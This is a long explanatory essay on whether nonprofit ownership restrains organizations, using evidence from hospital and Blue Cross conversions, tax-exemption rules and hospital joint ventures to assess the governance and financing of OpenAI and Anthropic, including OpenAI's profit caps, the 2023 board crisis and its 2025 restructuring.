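Hospitals and insurers sometimes change their legal form, so researchers can compare the same organization's behavior under each. The nonprofit Blue Cross plans are a good case because they were the largest insurer in almost every state (Hall and Conover, 2003, *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions*). Hall and Conover studied four states where plans became for-profit. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Blue Cross reorganizations in N.C., N.J. prompt fears on premiums, service*, they found no major harm but warned that premiums might rise wherever a plan dominated its market.

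Later work supported the warning. *Does it Matter if Your Health Insurer is For-Profit?*, a 2012 working paper by Dafny and Ramanarayanan on conversions in 11 states, found no significant effect on average premiums. But the published version (Dafny 2019) showed that premiums rose in markets where the converting plan had a large share, and that its rivals raised theirs too. Medicaid enrollment also rose in those markets, probably because families could no longer afford private cover. Dafny saw no sign that quality improved to match the prices, and no evidence that small for-profit insurers charge large employers differently from small nonprofit ones. PNHP, an advocacy group that campaigns for a single public insurer, reprints her conclusions in *What happens when not-for-profit insurers convert to for-profit?*.

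This is some of the best evidence that nonprofit status restrains organizations. A dominant nonprofit insurer charged less than it could have until its legal form changed. For hospitals, *Does Ownership Matter?* cites a pooled analysis of studies comparing nonprofits with for-profits, which found payments for care 19% higher at for-profits, although the underlying studies varied a great deal.

The largest recent study of hospitals changing hands, *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), compares 258 government hospitals that came under private control between 2000 and 2018 with public hospitals that kept their owner. The privatized hospitals had been losing 4% of revenue. According to the paper's first version, their finances improved as the new operators raised revenue per patient by about 6% while treating 8.4% fewer patients. Medicaid admissions fell by nearly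 15%. A later revision also reports higher death rates among older patients. It estimates about 920 additional deaths a year against $694 million in annual savings for local governments, or roughly $750,000 saved for each additional death.

Nurse staffing does not seem to be the reason. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute that summarized the first version, reported that privatization left nursing staffs unchanged. A review of 13 studies from several high-income countries also found that quality typically fell after privatization, according to Medical Xpress (2024). But "private" in the American study includes both nonprofit and for-profit operators, so the study shows what happens when a hospital loses a government owner and provides little evidence about which kind of private owner is better.

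Private-equity firms, which buy businesses to resell at a profit, have the strongest reason of any for-profit owners to cut costs quickly. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta et al., 2024) found that private-equity ownership of American nursing homes raised deaths among short-stay Medicare patients by about 11%. The study used patients' distance from different homes to separate the effect of the owner from the kind of patient each home attracted. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* tracked each hospital's share of the Medicaid births in its region. After a purchase, the share fell by 15% at hospitals that had been nonprofit and by 6% at those that were already for-profit. The nonprofits had started with a larger share, so they had apparently been accepting patients whom the new owners did not want.

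Individual cases can show sharper differences than the averages. In 2019 HCA, the largest for-profit hospital chain in the United States, bought the nonprofit Mission Health system in Asheville, North Carolina, for $1.5 billion. *Patients as Stakeholders* (Buck, 2026) reports that profits then grew, hundreds of doctors left, and investigators linked four deaths in 2022 and 2023 to lapses in care. Critics of hospital sales often cite Mission, but one case cannot show what usually happens.

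### What the public gets for the tax exemption

Nonprofit hospitals pay no federal income tax and usually no property tax, and they can borrow through tax-exempt bonds. In return, the Internal Revenue Service expected them until 1969 to treat people who could not pay, as far as their finances allowed. That year it adopted the community benefit standard, which counts promoting the community's health as charitable in itself. The IRS weighs all the circumstances, including whether the emergency room is open to everyone, whether local people control the board, and whether surpluses go into care, training or research. Since 2010 hospitals have also had to assess local health needs every three years, publish a financial assistance policy, and limit what they charge patients who qualify for it. No federal rule sets a minimum amount of free care.

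The health policy organization KFF estimated that in 2020 nonprofit hospitals' tax exemption was worth about $28 billion and that they spent about $16 billion on charity care, or about 57 cents of free care for each dollar of tax relief. Hospitals object that the comparison leaves out other benefits, such as training doctors and treating Medicaid patients at a loss. But for-profit hospitals provide some free care while paying tax, so the public gains from the exemption only what nonprofits do beyond that.

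Nonprofit hospitals seem to provide modestly more unpaid or unprofitable care than for-profit ones. In McHugh and colleagues' sample, care that nobody paid for came to 9% at nonprofit hospitals and 7% at for-profits. Eggleston and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of unprofitable care, and most found that for-profits provided less or that there was no difference. Studies that accounted for local competition, or followed hospitals over time, mostly found no gap, so a hospital's location may matter more than its ownership.

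A nonprofit's particular mission can affect which services it offers. In *Mission vs. Margin*, Schulte, Staiger and colleagues (2025) studied hospitals that joined larger systems between 2009 and 2022. Compared with hospitals that were not acquired, those that joined Catholic systems became 10 percentage points more likely to offer chaplaincy and 4 points more likely to offer charity care. Hospitals that joined other systems became less likely to keep a maternity unit. Both groups cut operating expenses and staff by similar amounts, so the Catholic systems protected the services named in their mission and economized elsewhere.

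### How nonprofit boards reward managers

*Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2026) offers one reason why nonprofit hospitals so often act like businesses. It studies the boards of American hospitals and hospital systems from 2000 to 2018. Nonprofit systems averaged 19.8 directors and for-profit systems nine. The typical independent director of a for-profit system earned $270,000 a year and held $594,000 of its shares. Nonprofit directors usually earned nothing and tended to know less about health care and finance.

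These boards still responded to financial results. Chief executives' pay and job security rose and fell with profits, but their pay showed no link to nonfinancial measures of performance. Hospitals have many such measures, including death rates and the amount of charity care.

Pay of this kind weakens the effect of the ban on distributing profits without violating it. In the earlier example, a nonprofit manager who valued a dollar of savings at 50 cents resisted any saving below $12. If a bonus raises that value to 70 cents, the threshold falls to about $8.60. Lewellen and colleagues caution that weak oversight does not prove that results are worse, since people who choose to run a nonprofit may care about its mission anyway.

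Nonprofit hospitals also face less outside pressure from takeovers. Hospital systems bought about 4.8% of for-profit hospitals each year, and the rate for similar nonprofits was 2 percentage points lower. States that supervised sales strictly had fewer takeovers, but some failing nonprofits there closed instead of finding a buyer, so a rule meant to protect a charity can leave a town without its hospital.

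### Rivals that copy each other

In a second paper on California's bonus payments, *Hospital Market Structure And The Behavior Of Not-For-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals with many for-profit rivals nearby responded much more strongly to the payments than nonprofits with few. Differences in their finances did not explain this, and he thought competition was the likelier cause. The makeup of nonprofit boards also varied between markets in a way consistent with for-profit competition making them more commercial.

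Nonprofits can also improve care at competing for-profits. The health economists David Grabowski and Richard Hirth reported in 2003 that American for-profit nursing homes provided better care where nonprofits had a larger share of the market. Their explanation is that if families who cannot judge quality choose nonprofits to be safe, the for-profits are left with better-informed families. Those families will notice poor care, so the for-profits have to improve.

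Both effects complicate side-by-side comparisons. If nonprofits raise the standard of nearby for-profits, while the for-profits push the nonprofits to chase revenue, a study comparing the two in the same town would find little difference, even if the town would be much worse off without its nonprofits. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledged that their review did not focus on such spillovers, and noted an argument that for-profits may make a whole market more productive.

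Grabowski and Hirth's explanation requires families to know which nursing homes are nonprofit, but patients often do not know whether a provider is. Buck cites a survey in which fewer than half of the people familiar with a local hospital could correctly say who owned it.

### What could carry over to an AI developer

Most of the nonprofits in these studies provided the care or insurance themselves, so their record is evidence about nonprofit AI developers. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's operating company is a nonprofit. Whether a nonprofit or a trust at the top can restrain a profit-making company is a separate question.

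Duggan's finding could carry over to AI, because it concerns how managers respond to money and has little to do with medicine. If nonprofit hospitals responded to a $3 million bonus just as for-profit ones did, a nonprofit AI laboratory would probably respond to a contract worth billions. The finding on executive pay should also carry over, and the problem may be worse in AI. Hospital boards could see death rates and still seem to have paid executives for financial results. An AI company's board that wanted to pay for safety would have to rely on newer and more disputed measures.

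Dafny's result would apply only to a developer with power over prices. A nonprofit that dominated its market might hold prices down, but one with several close rivals could not raise them much anyway. The results on copying suggest that a lone nonprofit among commercial laboratories would come to resemble them. Grabowski and Hirth's more hopeful mechanism depends on customers who choose a supplier because it is a nonprofit, and such customers are likely to be as scarce among chatbot users as among patients.

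Other findings depend on how Americans pay for health care. Medicare sets its own rates, so a hospital cannot charge those patients more for better nursing, and the easiest ways to make money are to trim costs and pick profitable patients. An AI company sets its own prices and can charge more for a better model. It also has no close equivalent of the Medicaid patient, on whom a hospital loses money because the state pays less than the care costs. Free users cost money too, but a company may want them for advertising or future sales.

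Measurement is a greater obstacle. Hospital researchers can count deaths within 30 days and know which hospital each patient entered. They have data on several thousand hospitals and millions of patients, yet they disagree about whether for-profit ownership raises the risk of death by 2%, by much more, or not at all. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and each has its own structure, so a statistical comparison could not detect an effect of that size. Harm to people other than a model's users would be even harder to count, because a victim may never learn which model an attacker used.

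Inputs may be easier to measure than outcomes. McHugh and colleagues learned a good deal by asking nurses whether their workload was safe. An outside body could ask the people who test AI models whether they have enough time and computing power to test them properly, and publish each company's answers. These staff would need protection from their employers, and those who own shares in the company might hesitate to report bad news.

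## How organizations without owners raise capital

Testing an AI model takes computing power, and building one takes far more. A nonprofit that runs short of money cannot sell new shares as a company can, because nobody may receive its profits. It has to grow on gifts, retained surpluses, loans, or partnerships with businesses that have investors. Hansmann argued in a 1981 article on taxation that this handicap could justify exempting nonprofits from corporate income tax, since an untaxed surplus partly makes up for the lack of shareholders' money.

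Saving up is slow. A hospital with revenue of $500 million and a 2% margin keeps $10 million a year, so it would need 20 years to pay for a $200 million wing.

### Borrowing for a hospital wing

Nonprofit hospitals usually borrow for large projects. A state or local authority issues bonds and passes the money to the hospital, which repays it from its own revenue. Bondholders owe no federal income tax on the interest, so they accept a lower rate. An investor who pays 37% tax keeps $3.15 of every $5 in taxable interest, and is better off with $4 tax-free. A hospital that borrows $200 million at 4% instead of 5% saves $2 million a year, which is a fifth of a $10 million surplus.

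Lenders finance nonprofit hospitals because demand for care is steady and insurers reliably pay for it. They usually set conditions, such as a minimum cash reserve and earnings that exceed yearly repayments by a fixed margin. A hospital that falls short may have to hire an outside consultant. Nonprofit hospitals therefore have to satisfy investors even though they have no shareholders, which may be one reason their boards reward executives for financial results.

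Loans are a poor way to pay for uncertain research. Suppose a project has one chance in ten of succeeding and otherwise loses everything. A lender who puts in $100 must get back $1,000 when the project succeeds just to break even on average, and hardly any borrower could agree to 900% interest. A shareholder can accept the same odds because a share's value has no upper limit.

### What the insurers said they needed

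Health insurers need capital mainly as a reserve against claims. The Blue Cross plans that converted in the 1990s and early 2000s said they also needed shareholders' money for computer systems and acquisitions, and to keep up with for-profit rivals. They could also pay for mergers with shares instead of cash. Blue Cross of California moved much of its business into a new company, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of it to the public in 1993.

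In 2002 CareFirst, the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland and the Washington area, applied to convert to a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion. Maryland's insurance commissioner refused in 2003, and CareFirst is still a large nonprofit insurer. Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit that runs both a health plan and hospitals, has never had shareholders and took in more than $110 billion in 2024. WellPoint used its shares to buy insurers across the country, but the nonprofits seem to have been able to survive without that kind of expansion.

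AI developers make the stronger claim that without equity they could not do the work at all.

### OpenAI's gifts and its first investors

*Who should control AI?* (Griffin, 2025) reports that OpenAI's founders hoped for $1 billion in donations but had raised only $137 million three years after the 2015 launch. OpenAI's own account (2024) also lists computing credits and discounts worth at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, and $1.8 million from Amazon. The cash donations came to less than 1.5% of the approximately $10 billion that OpenAI estimated by 2019 it would need to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

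OpenAI had no products to earn a surplus and no steady income to borrow against, so its remaining option was a partnership with investors. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money and give employees a stake. Returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would negotiate later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. Any returns above a cap would go to the nonprofit. The first round raised over $100 million, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion.

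An investor who puts in $1 billion with a cap of 100 times can receive at most $100 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $150 billion, the nonprofit gets the other $50 billion. The table compares that cap with a cap of seven times on the same $1 billion.

| What the stake would pay without a cap | Cap of 100 times: investor / nonprofit | Cap of 7 times: investor / nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
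| $5 billion | $5 billion / nothing | $5 billion / nothing |
| $40 billion | $40 billion / nothing | $7 billion / $33 billion |
| $150 billion | $100 billion / $50 billion | $7 billion / $143 billion |

The cap on returns also determines the lowest chance of success an investor should accept. Ignoring the time the investor has to wait, an investment capped at 100 times the original stake breaks even on average if the venture has a 1% chance of reaching the cap and otherwise returns nothing. With a cap of seven times, the chance has to be about 14%.

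Microsoft's cap was close to seven times its investment. The Conversation (2026) puts it at 100 times, but Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. The figure came out in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft reached a jury. A Microsoft board memo from January 2023 set a target of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, California Insider reported from the trial. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collected public statements about the caps, notes that Sam Altman was already describing them as "single digits" in 2021.

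Under the memo, the $92 billion would also rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Before inflation, four annual increases would bring the cap to about $191 billion and ten to about $570 billion. The nonprofit would get nothing from Microsoft's stake until OpenAI had paid the full amount, so the cap was worth less to the charity the longer OpenAI took to pay.

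### Why the cap went

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, which Fortune (2024) called the largest venture capital round in history. According to The Conversation, the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business whose investors could own shares without a cap. That December OpenAI argued publicly for conventional shares. The next round, led by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, also depended on a change of structure. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, reported that OpenAI would lose $19 billion if it missed the year-end deadline, though that is a weak source for so large a number.

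OpenAI met the deadline. Since October 2025, all its stockholders, including the OpenAI Foundation, have shared any rise in the company's value in proportion to their holdings. In the restructuring, the Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps and received its 26% stake. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in December 2025.

Michael Dorff doubts that so generous a limit on returns could deter investors, which is reasonable if the limit was 100 times their investment. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in 2024, and a hundredfold gain from there would require a company worth over $15 trillion. But at Microsoft's multiple of about seven, a 2024 investor would have reached the cap at a valuation of around $1.1 trillion, ignoring later share issues. New investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections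 point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. A cap of about seven times would therefore have cost the 2024 investors money within about two years. Venture investors also rely on a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, so they have reason to resist a cap that applies only to the successes.

Donors and lenders could not replace these investors in 2024, so the investors could set the terms. A profit cap negotiated when a company is small is likely to face the same pressure each time the company needs a larger sum.

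### The scale in 2026

The Anthropic figures below come from its stock-market filing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports of what it told investors, chiefly Tom's Hardware and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
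| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Money for the future | $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit at the end of September | $122 billion raised in March |
| Spending ahead | $895.4 billion committed, mostly for computing | $856 billion planned for computing and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

Anthropic's commitments are nearly 600 times the $1.5 billion that HCA paid for the Mission Health system. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, which arose because the company's value had risen and increased the value of loans that investors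 can convert into its shares.

OpenAI's losses involve far more actual cash. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). It expects to use up another $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), and the money it raised in March could run out in 2028.

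### How much of this needs shareholders

Anthropic has spent little of what investors gave it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. In November it raised another $81.3 billion in its public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

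*Anthropic's IPO* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $2.98 billion on revenue of $386 million in 2024, and a loss of $8.06 billion in 2025. Adding the $1.26 billion loss that Lévesque cites for the first nine months of 2026 brings the total to about $12.3 billion, roughly 90 times the cash OpenAI raised in donations. Somebody had to bear these losses before anyone knew whether the product would sell. Retained surplus could not have covered them, and a lender would not have financed them without a guarantee.

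Unspent money also matters, because a supplier is more willing to sign a contract for computing power with a customer that has $100 billion in the bank. Many of Anthropic's contracts require payment whether or not it uses the computing power, including at least $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a developer that buys enough computing power for tenfold yearly growth but grows only fivefold goes bankrupt.

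Debt pays for much of the hardware. In one type of deal, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and the chipmaker Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October. Hospitals pay for new wings in a fairly similar way, and a nonprofit could in principle rent chips like this too. But Broadcom backs the debt, and chips lose value much faster than buildings. Anthropic can also draw up to $77 billion in loans that convert into shares, which a pure nonprofit cannot offer.

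An independent company needs equity to build the most advanced AI if it has to fund years of losses while competing with rivals that have investors. The argument for equity is weaker for a developer that already has large revenue, and it does not apply to one that is content to build smaller models.

### Public models and nonprofit laboratories

Governments can also pay for work that has no prospect of profit. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) propose "public AI", meaning models that public bodies fund and govern and anyone can use. It might take the form of a national agency or a public alternative to commercial chatbots. They warn that such a service risks irrelevance unless it is roughly as good as private ones, though even an unpopular one would teach officials how the technology works.

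Public institutions and nonprofits have helped build some language models. In 2022 about a thousand researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, which covers 46 languages. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in 2025, along with details of its training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, publishes the data and code behind its OLMo models. This lets outsiders study how training shapes a model's behavior, which commercial developers rarely allow.

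These are useful research tools, but none matches the strongest commercial models. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia together promised the Allen Institute $152 million, which is more than OpenAI received in total cash donations but less than Anthropic's operating expenses for one day in the third quarter of 2026.

A government could spend much more. The Apollo program cost about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, or roughly $260 billion in 2020 prices, close to the $278 billion that OpenAI expects to spend beyond its income by 2030. But a developer that relies on public money depends on whoever is in office. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the limits the company placed on military use of its technology. A laboratory funded only by the government would have found those limits much harder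 to defend.

### Civica Rx

In 2018, several American hospital systems and three philanthropies founded Civica Rx, a nonprofit drug producer, because old, cheap injectable drugs kept running short. The founders supplied the starting capital, and member hospitals sign multi-year contracts for part of what they expect to use. These contracts partly substitute for shareholders because a manufacturer can plan around guaranteed sales. Civica began delivering drugs made by existing manufacturers in 2019 and has since built its own plant in Virginia. Its members have about a third of the country's hospital beds.

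Civica has been slower with products that are harder to make. In 2022 it said it would start selling insulin in 2024 for no more than $30 a vial, but it missed that date.

Civica could start small because generic drugs are predictable. Their patents have expired, their recipes do not change, and hospitals know roughly how much they will need next year. A leading AI model may be out of date within months, so few buyers would commit to one for five years. Civica's model would better suit a group of hospitals or universities that paid jointly for a modest AI model they could inspect, or for a laboratory that tests commercial models. Either would cost far less than competing at the frontier, and members would expect to use what they paid for.

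## Nonprofit control of a profit-making business, from hospital partnerships to OpenAI

A nonprofit that needs more money than it can raise from gifts and loans can let investors into its business and try to keep control. Some American hospitals did this in the 1990s by forming partnerships with for-profit chains. The IRS then had to decide whether the charity behind each hospital still deserved its tax exemption, which depended mostly on who controlled the partnership. OpenAI's structure closely followed this body of law when it took in investors two decades later.

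### Two imaginary hospitals

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998) describes two hypothetical cases in which a nonprofit that runs a hospital forms a new company with a for-profit hospital chain. In both, the nonprofit contributes its hospital and all its other operating assets, the chain contributes assets of its own, and they split the earnings in proportion to their contributions. The nonprofit plans to spend its share on grants for local health care. It keeps its tax exemption in the first case and loses it in the second.

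| | Charity keeps its exemption | Charity loses its exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Three directors from the charity, two from the chain | Three from each |
| Purpose | The community's health overrides profit, in binding documents | No binding duty to serve the community |
| Contracts that need the board's approval | Any above a set amount | Only "unusually large" ones |
| Daily management | An unrelated firm, whose contract renews only if both sides agree | A subsidiary of the chain, which can renew its own contract |
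| Top executives | The board chooses them | The charity agrees in advance to two people who used to work for the chain |

With three votes out of five, the charity's directors could open a clinic for uninsured patients even if the chain objected. If the board were evenly split, they could block the chain's proposals but would need at least one of its votes to pass their own. The IRS also worried that, in the second case, the charity's directors would learn about their own hospital mainly from executives with ties to the chain.

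Losing its tax exemption costs a charity money, but it does not close the hospital or remove the chain from the partnership. The IRS was deciding only whether the public should keep subsidizing the arrangement.

### St. David's and Columbia/HCA

St. David's was a charity that owned a hospital and other facilities in Austin, Texas. In 1996, under financial strain, it formed a partnership with Columbia/HCA (now HCA), a chain that ran 180 hospitals and wanted to enter central Austin. St. David's put in all its facilities, HCA put in the ones it owned nearby, and an HCA subsidiary called Galen took over daily management. The IRS audited St. David's in 1998 and later revoked its exemption. St. David's paid its 1996 taxes under protest and sued for a refund.

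The charity had kept a good many powers:

- Each partner appointed half the board, and nothing could pass without a majority of both halves, so St. David's could veto any proposal.
- Galen had to run the hospitals to the community benefit standard, the IRS's usual test for a charitable hospital. If Galen endangered the exemption, St. David's could cancel its contract.
- St. David's chose the first chief executive, with HCA's approval, and could dismiss any chief executive on its own.
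- It could ask to dissolve the partnership if a change in the law threatened its exemption.

A trial judge found the case clear enough to rule for St. David's without a trial, and ordered the government to refund the tax and pay about $950,000 in legal costs. A federal appeals court threw out that ruling in November 2003. Judge Garza (2003), in *St. David's Health Care System versus United States of America*, accepted that the partnership did important work for Austin but held that this did not settle the matter. The court would presume that the business served profit if a for-profit partner had "either formal or effective control", and that it served charity if the charity kept control.

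Garza then asked whether St. David's could use each of its powers in practice. Its veto let it block proposals but not initiate them. The board dealt only with major decisions, so it could not overrule Galen on ordinary ones, and Galen had a contract until 2050 and earned a percentage of revenue. St. David's could sue if Galen neglected the community, but it was unlikely to do so over every lapse. The chief executive was supposed to report each year on charity care, but apparently nobody wrote such a report until the IRS began its audit, and St. David's did not claim to have punished anyone for it.

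St. David's weakest power was its ability to dissolve the partnership. Neither partner could compete in Austin for two years after a breakup. HCA would still have had its hospitals elsewhere in the country, but St. David's, which worked only in Austin, would in effect have ceased to exist. Garza thought HCA might well ignore a threat to dissolve.

The appeals court sent the question of who controlled the partnership to trial. In March 2004 a jury found that St. David's had kept enough control, so the charity kept its exemption with only half the votes (Sullivan and Mack 2004, *Court Decision and IRS Revenue Ruling Provide Additional Support*). But a jury's verdict on one set of contracts doesn't set a general rule. Woods (2004), in *The Fifth Circuit's Decision in St. David's Health Care System*, took the appeals ruling to mean that a charity needs practical control, not just theoretical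 control.

Two months after the verdict, the IRS accepted a different kind of evenly split venture. A university and a video-training company each appointed three of the six directors, but the university alone approved the curriculum, teaching materials and instructors, and set the standard for passing. Sullivan and Mack call this targeted control, because the charity has final authority only over the decisions that carry out its purpose. The venture was a small part of the university's work, whereas St. David's had put all its assets into its partnership.

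These decisions suggest testing any charity with a profit-making business by checking who can appoint the board, block a decision, start something new, dismiss the managers and end the arrangement, and whether the charity could bear the consequences of using each power. Neither the IRS nor the courts examined whether patients fared better where the charity was in control, which limits the test as evidence.

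### How OpenAI followed the hospital rules

In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) traced OpenAI's 2019 structure back to these cases. OpenAI organized its for-profit arm as a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners mostly supply money. The nonprofit owned the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. The same general partner managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a 49% stake.

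The board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole business, although the nonprofit probably owned no more than half of it. Unlike St. David's, which had shared a board with HCA, the nonprofit did not share its board with anyone. Aprill and colleagues point to Garza's presumption that a partnership serves charity if the charity keeps control.

The contracts went further than the law required. According to the nonprofit's tax filings, the partnership had to put charitable purposes ahead of profit and give the nonprofit fair terms or better. Aprill and colleagues found that this wording resembled the IRS's 2004 ruling, though the ruling did not apply to OpenAI. OpenAI also warned investors that it might never make a profit and that it would be wise to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

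This was a stronger position than that of the charity that kept its tax exemption in the hypothetical hospital cases of 1998. Aprill and colleagues still warned that even the most careful structure achieves nothing unless directors do their duty.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, wrote afterwards that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". She denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work, although the press reported that some of them thought Altman was too focused on expansion.

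Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave if Altman did not return. Microsoft offered jobs to him, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to any employee who wanted one. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Adam D'Angelo was the only independent director among them who stayed. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer at board meetings.

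On paper, nobody could have overruled OpenAI's directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review (2025), attributes their defeat to "superstakeholders", people whom a company cannot work without and who also have a share in its future profits. Companies that want to protect a mission usually try to restrain shareholders. OpenAI had done so, but it had also given shares in future profits to its engineers and to Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can complain or sell, but OpenAI's engineers could stop the company's work by taking jobs elsewhere, and Altman had once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze it.

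Both groups had a lot of money at stake. When the board acted, employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Outside investors began to pull out, and some considered marking their stakes down to zero. The sale went through in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's $29 billion.

The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about motives. Staff might have rallied to Altman even without shares, since the directors explained little and a sudden dismissal would also alarm employees who had only a salary. Aprill and colleagues make the more modest point that the employees' letter might have been more persuasive if its signatories had not stood to gain from the company's value.

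OpenAI's staff had a reason to favor profit because they held shares, but their power came from their scarce skills. Engineers paid only in cash would have had less reason to defend the company's valuation, but they could still have left together.

The Harvard chapter suggests tying employees' shares to the company's safety record. It also suggests paying staff in cash, using loans that turn into shares if the company abandons its mission. It notes that safety is hard to measure, that harm may appear long after the shares have vested, and that few investors want to lend on such terms. Neither idea would have reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers.

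Like St. David's, OpenAI's board had a power that it could not use without risking the whole enterprise, and the other side knew it. In Garza's terms, the board had formal control that November, but the staff and Microsoft together had effective control.

### The agreement of October 2025

OpenAI announced plans in December 2024 to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, and after months of negotiation the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept some of its powers. OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum recording the terms. Delaware set matching conditions, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

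The Foundation appoints all the company's directors through the special share, called Class N, and can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other stock with the right to vote on directors. Only the Foundation can decide to give up the Class N share.

Shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of campaigners and lawyers, notes that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation voted its original 26% of the shares against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be voted in favor, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement. The Foundation would find it harder to protect its directors without those shares.

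The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over AI models. OpenAI created the committee in 2024 and made Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair. OpenAI (2025) had already said before the restructuring that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Under the agreement, the committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over its safety and security decisions. The chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives all the information its directors get.

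The agreement also requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security matters. On other matters, such as pricing or lobbying, they balance the mission and those interests, as directors of any public benefit corporation do.

This resembles the targeted control that the IRS accepted for the university, but it is easier to tell which decisions concern curriculum than which concern safety. Aguilar and Bracy point out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security". The term clearly covers a decision to release a model that could help hackers, but a military contract is harder to classify. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee reviewed the company's deal with the Pentagon.

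The Foundation has much less control than its predecessor had in 2019, when it managed the entire business and could put the mission first in every decision. Under the old terms, Microsoft's license also excluded artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The Foundation can now influence such a system only through its power over directors and safety.

### OpenAI's case and its critics, a year later

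Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, defended the deal, saying it let OpenAI keep innovating while making safety its first priority. Taylor, who chairs both boards, praised the new structure too (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). An ordinary PBC would have no outside committee able to stop a release and no rule forbidding directors from considering shareholders' interests. OpenAI could therefore fairly claim that its nonprofit had more power over safety than most of its rivals' owners would want.

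There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit, that it had formally asked for two models to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which had opposed the restructuring, quoted this testimony as encouraging but noted that Kolter had not explained when or why the delays happened.

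The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in October 2025 that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Two formal delays are at least some evidence that it has, but they cannot show how the committee would act if a delay threatened a large share of the company's revenue.

Critics mainly object to who sits on the boards. When OpenAI restructured, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company. The agreement gave the Foundation a year to find one more director who would serve only on its own board. In July 2026 it added David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both also joined the company's board, and both run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

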